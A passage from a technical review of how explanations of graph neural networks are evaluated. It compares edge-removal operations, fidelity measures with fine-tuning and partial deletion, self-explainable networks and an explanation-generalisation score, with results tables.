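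Di Mauro and colleagues measured how much this matters by using both operations at both stages:

1. Give every edge a gate between 0 and 1, and compute integrated gradients as all the gates open together.
2. To build a structural ranking, apply the gates before the network computes degrees or attention. To build a message ranking, apply them to the finished messages.
3. Remove the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of edges in each ranking, once by structural deletion and once by message suppression.
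4. Record how far the logit of the originally predicted class falls, and take the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means a larger fall.

They used nine datasets for classifying whole graphs, four synthetic and five real. For each combination of dataset and network type, they trained ten networks at each depth from two to five layers and explained up to 50 test graphs per network. Nine of the 22 combinations served as controls because they used GIN, on which the two tests should agree. The tests agreed in all nine, to within 0.00001 on the logit.

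They excluded two of the other combinations because the networks predicted the same class for nearly every molecule. The table gives the remaining 11. Each lead is a difference between two areas, and a lead of 0.5 corresponds to an average difference of one logit over the range tested.

| Dataset and network | Structural ranking's lead under structural deletion | Message ranking's lead under message suppression | Sum |
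|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | 3.123 |
| SPMotif, GCN | 0.090 | 0.407 | 0.497 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
| MUTAG, GCN | 0.438 | 0.300 | 0.738 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 1.114 |
| BACE, GCN | 0.484 | 0.353 | 0.838 |
| Reddit-Binary, GCN | 0.572 | 0.681 | 1.253 |
| MUTAG, GATv2 | 0.132 | 0.165 | 0.297 |
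| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.275 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.533 |

A nonzero sum means that the gap between the two rankings depends on how the test removes edges. The sum was clearly positive in 10 of the 11 combinations. In nine of those, both leads were positive, so each ranking did better than the other when the test used the operation that had produced it.

On Synth-Dist, a synthetic task about the distance between two motifs, the message ranking had the larger area in both tests. On BA-2Motifs, the effect was unclear overall and changed with depth, from 0.43 with two layers to −0.92 with four.

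The nine matched wins are circular in the same way as occlusion's good results on a masking test. The evidence is unusually clean because only the removal operation changed, while the attribution method, the networks and the graphs stayed the same. The GIN controls also make a programming error an unlikely explanation.

When the test measured the predicted probability instead of the logit, the counts were again 10 and nine, but for a different set of combinations. Networks treat each undirected edge as two directed ones, so the main test could remove one direction and leave the other. When the researchers removed both directions together, all 11 combinations had a positive sum and two positive leads.

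The results for GNNExplainer were less consistent. In seven of the 11 combinations, the same ranking from its usual implementation scored differently in the two tests. But when Di Mauro and colleagues also built a structural version, each version scored better than the other under its own operation in only four combinations. Repeated runs on the same graph often gave weakly correlated rankings, and the rankings had not stabilized after 1,600 steps, so those four results may be weak evidence about the method in general.

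They also compared GNNExplainer with SubgraphX by structurally deleting the same number of edges for each. Deleting the edges GNNExplainer chose changed the predicted class more often in seven of nine combinations of dataset and network. The difference was 7.2 percentage points on Mutagenicity with GCN. In the BBBP test by Yuan and colleagues, SubgraphX had scored about three times as high as GNNExplainer. The two tests used different measures and networks, so they don't directly contradict each other.

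The right way to remove an edge depends on the question. A chemist needs structural deletion to find out what the network would predict for a molecule without a certain bond, and message suppression to find out whether the information crossing that bond mattered, with the molecule otherwise unchanged. When the question doesn't settle the choice, Di Mauro and colleagues recommend reporting both. They do not claim that either operation is the correct one, that a larger area means a better explanation, or that their results rank attribution methods.

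Their evidence covers only networks that classify whole graphs. The three GATv2 combinations all involve molecules, so the evidence cannot show whether attention or the type of data explains the smaller leads for GATv2.

### Cut graphs as unfamiliar input

Both operations can also take a network outside its training data. Structural deletion can produce chemically implausible molecules. Message suppression keeps the graph intact but produces calculations that never occurred in training. In the attention example, the remaining weights of 0.3 and 0.1 add up to 0.4, whereas the full set of weights always added up to 1 in training.

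*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from MUTAG, where the nitro group that makes a molecule mutagenic has only two edges. Fidelity-minus keeps only those two edges, so the network has to classify a fragment much smaller than any molecule in its training data.

*GInX-Eval* found the problem in a network trained on the same data. The network's internal vectors for fragments of toxic molecules resembled those for non-toxic molecules, and it classified valid toxic fragments as non-toxic. A fragment that was the right explanation could therefore get a low score because the network misclassified it. On BA-2Motifs, random edges got the best score for preserving the prediction. On handwritten digits turned into graphs, the best score went to an attribution that reversed the known answer by ranking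 the irrelevant edges first.

### Fine-tuning, partial deletion and a combination of both

*GInX-Eval* extends the method of retraining after each deletion to graphs. It removes the top 10 per cent of edges from every training and test graph, continues training the network on the cut graphs, and measures test accuracy. It then repeats this with larger cuts. The score is 1 minus the accuracy, so it rises when the network needs the removed edges to predict accurately.

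In a test on synthetic graphs containing houses or grids, accuracy without fine-tuning fell even when the researchers removed the irrelevant edges first. With fine-tuning, removing irrelevant edges did not lower accuracy, while removing the edges of the motif lowered it sharply after the first 10 per cent.

When the researchers then compared methods by removing 10 to 30 per cent of edges, gradient methods and occlusion had the lowest scores on every dataset except Benzene. This is limited evidence against those methods, because on most datasets removing random edges did about as much damage as removing the known correct ones. The test therefore barely distinguished a perfect attribution from a random one. On MUTAG, a fine-tuned network was still 85 per cent accurate after losing half its edges at random, compared with about 91 per cent on intact graphs. As with retraining on text, the result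 also doesn't show whether the original network used the removed edges.

*GInX-Eval* also compared deleting edges with setting their weights to zero. Accuracy fell by about 0.1 when edges were deleted and by about 0.01 when their weights were set to zero. Setting the weight to zero did not suppress the message, because in the type of GIN layer the paper describes, a message is the neighbour's vector plus a term computed from the edge's weight. The neighbour's vector still gets through when the weight is zero, which explains how the two operations could differ so much on a network related to GIN.

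Zheng and colleagues leave the network unchanged and delete fewer edges at a time. For their version of fidelity-plus, they delete each edge of the explanation with probability 0.1 and average the result over 50 random draws. For fidelity-minus, they keep the whole explanation and keep each edge outside it with probability 0.9. The network therefore always receives a graph close to the original.

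To test these measures, they took planted motifs as the correct explanations, then dropped some correct edges from them and added wrong ones. They then calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the number of errors. The ideal correlation is −1 for fidelity-plus, which should fall as errors increase, and 1 for fidelity-minus.

| Network and dataset | Fidelity-plus, original | Fidelity-plus, partial deletion | Fidelity-minus, original | Fidelity-minus, partial deletion |
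|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
| GIN, BA-2Motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

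Partial deletion ranked the explanations almost perfectly in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, GIN on Tree-Grid, both the original and the new measures ranked them backwards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this network generalises poorly on that task. The test also assumes that the networks use the planted motifs, which they may not.

Deleting only a small fraction of edges dilutes the measured effect when the explanation is small. With a two-edge nitro group, 81 per cent of the random draws delete neither edge. Partial deletion also cannot remove the whole explanation reliably enough to show whether the network can use other evidence instead.

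The same group later combined fine-tuning with partial deletion in *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tune a copy of the model once, on inputs with random parts missing, and use it to evaluate every attribution method. Because the missing parts are random, they can't leak the label as attribution-guided deletions can. The test never removes a larger share of the input than the largest share removed in fine-tuning. For example, if that limit is 10 per cent of a 100-part input, and the test would otherwise remove half of a 40-part explanation, it removes 10 parts instead of 20.

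The main experiments cover images, time series and text, not graphs. The researchers added increasing amounts of noise to an attribution and checked whether each measure ranked the noisier versions as worse. The table gives the correlations for deleting the top-scored parts of CIFAR-100 images. The ideal value is −1. SmoothGrad Squared averages squared gradients over noisy copies of an image, and Grad-CAM weights an image network's internal features by their gradients.

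| Measure | SmoothGrad Squared | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fidelity | −0.68 | 0.81 |
| Retraining for each attribution | −0.66 | 0.99 |
| Partial deletion | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuning with partial deletion | −1.00 | −0.60 |

The combination was the only measure that put the noisy versions of Grad-CAM in roughly the right order. On text classifiers built from LSTMs, ordinary fidelity was already almost perfect, and Zheng and colleagues recommend simpler measures for models that are robust to missing inputs. But noisy copies of one attribution are easier to rank than two different methods of similar quality, so good results here don't guarantee a reliable comparison of methods such as gradients and occlusion.

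F-Fidelity can also help to choose the size of an explanation. Under idealised assumptions, its version of fidelity-plus provably rises until the explanation includes all the most influential parts, and falls once the explanation is much larger. A drawback is that the test evaluates explanations on the fine-tuned copy, which may rely on different parts of the input than the original model does.

A study that uses any of these repairs still has to choose how to remove edges and state its choice. For example, fine-tuning a GCN on structurally deleted graphs prepares it for the new degrees, but not necessarily for suppressed messages under the old degrees.

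### Good scores without an explanation

Even with familiar inputs, a good score doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Di Mauro and colleagues cite two papers by Azzolin and others on this. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable and Domain Invariant GNNs* (2025) shows that faithfulness measures are not interchangeable. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (2026) constructs explanations that score well without explaining the model.

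Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem with self-explainable networks, which produce an explanation along with each prediction. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) evaluated several of these networks and found limitations in both the networks and the measures of faithfulness.

Part of the difficulty may be that a subgraph cannot express every rule. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* adds a simple linear classifier to self-explainable graph networks, so that the graph network can handle a motif while the linear classifier handles a "greater than or equal" rule. Faithfulness improved almost tenfold at some settings on a task that combined the two, but did not really improve on a task where the linear classifier had no such role.

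### Grading explanations by generalisation

Zhang and colleagues propose scoring explanations by using them to train a new network and testing whether it does better on data unlike its training data. This score doesn't depend on removing edges from the explained network. They reason that an explanation that identifies the real cause of a label should help a network ignore patterns that hold only in the training set.

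They sort the graphs by a property such as molecular weight, divide them into four groups, and train on one group at a time. The training loss includes a penalty on the squared gradients at nodes that the explanation marks as irrelevant, which discourages the new network from relying on them. Testing on the other three groups gives the Explanation-Generalization Score:

score = (accuracy with the penalty − accuracy without it) / accuracy without it × 100%

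If the penalty raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.77, the score is 10 per cent. Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 networks on two synthetic and two molecular datasets to compare eight attribution methods. As a check, they also used the known correct nodes in the penalty, and they report that this significantly improved accuracy on the shifted data.

The score does not measure faithfulness, because a method that ignored the original network could still score well by always marking the right chemical group. If the network relies on a spurious pattern, a faithful explanation of it would probably score badly.
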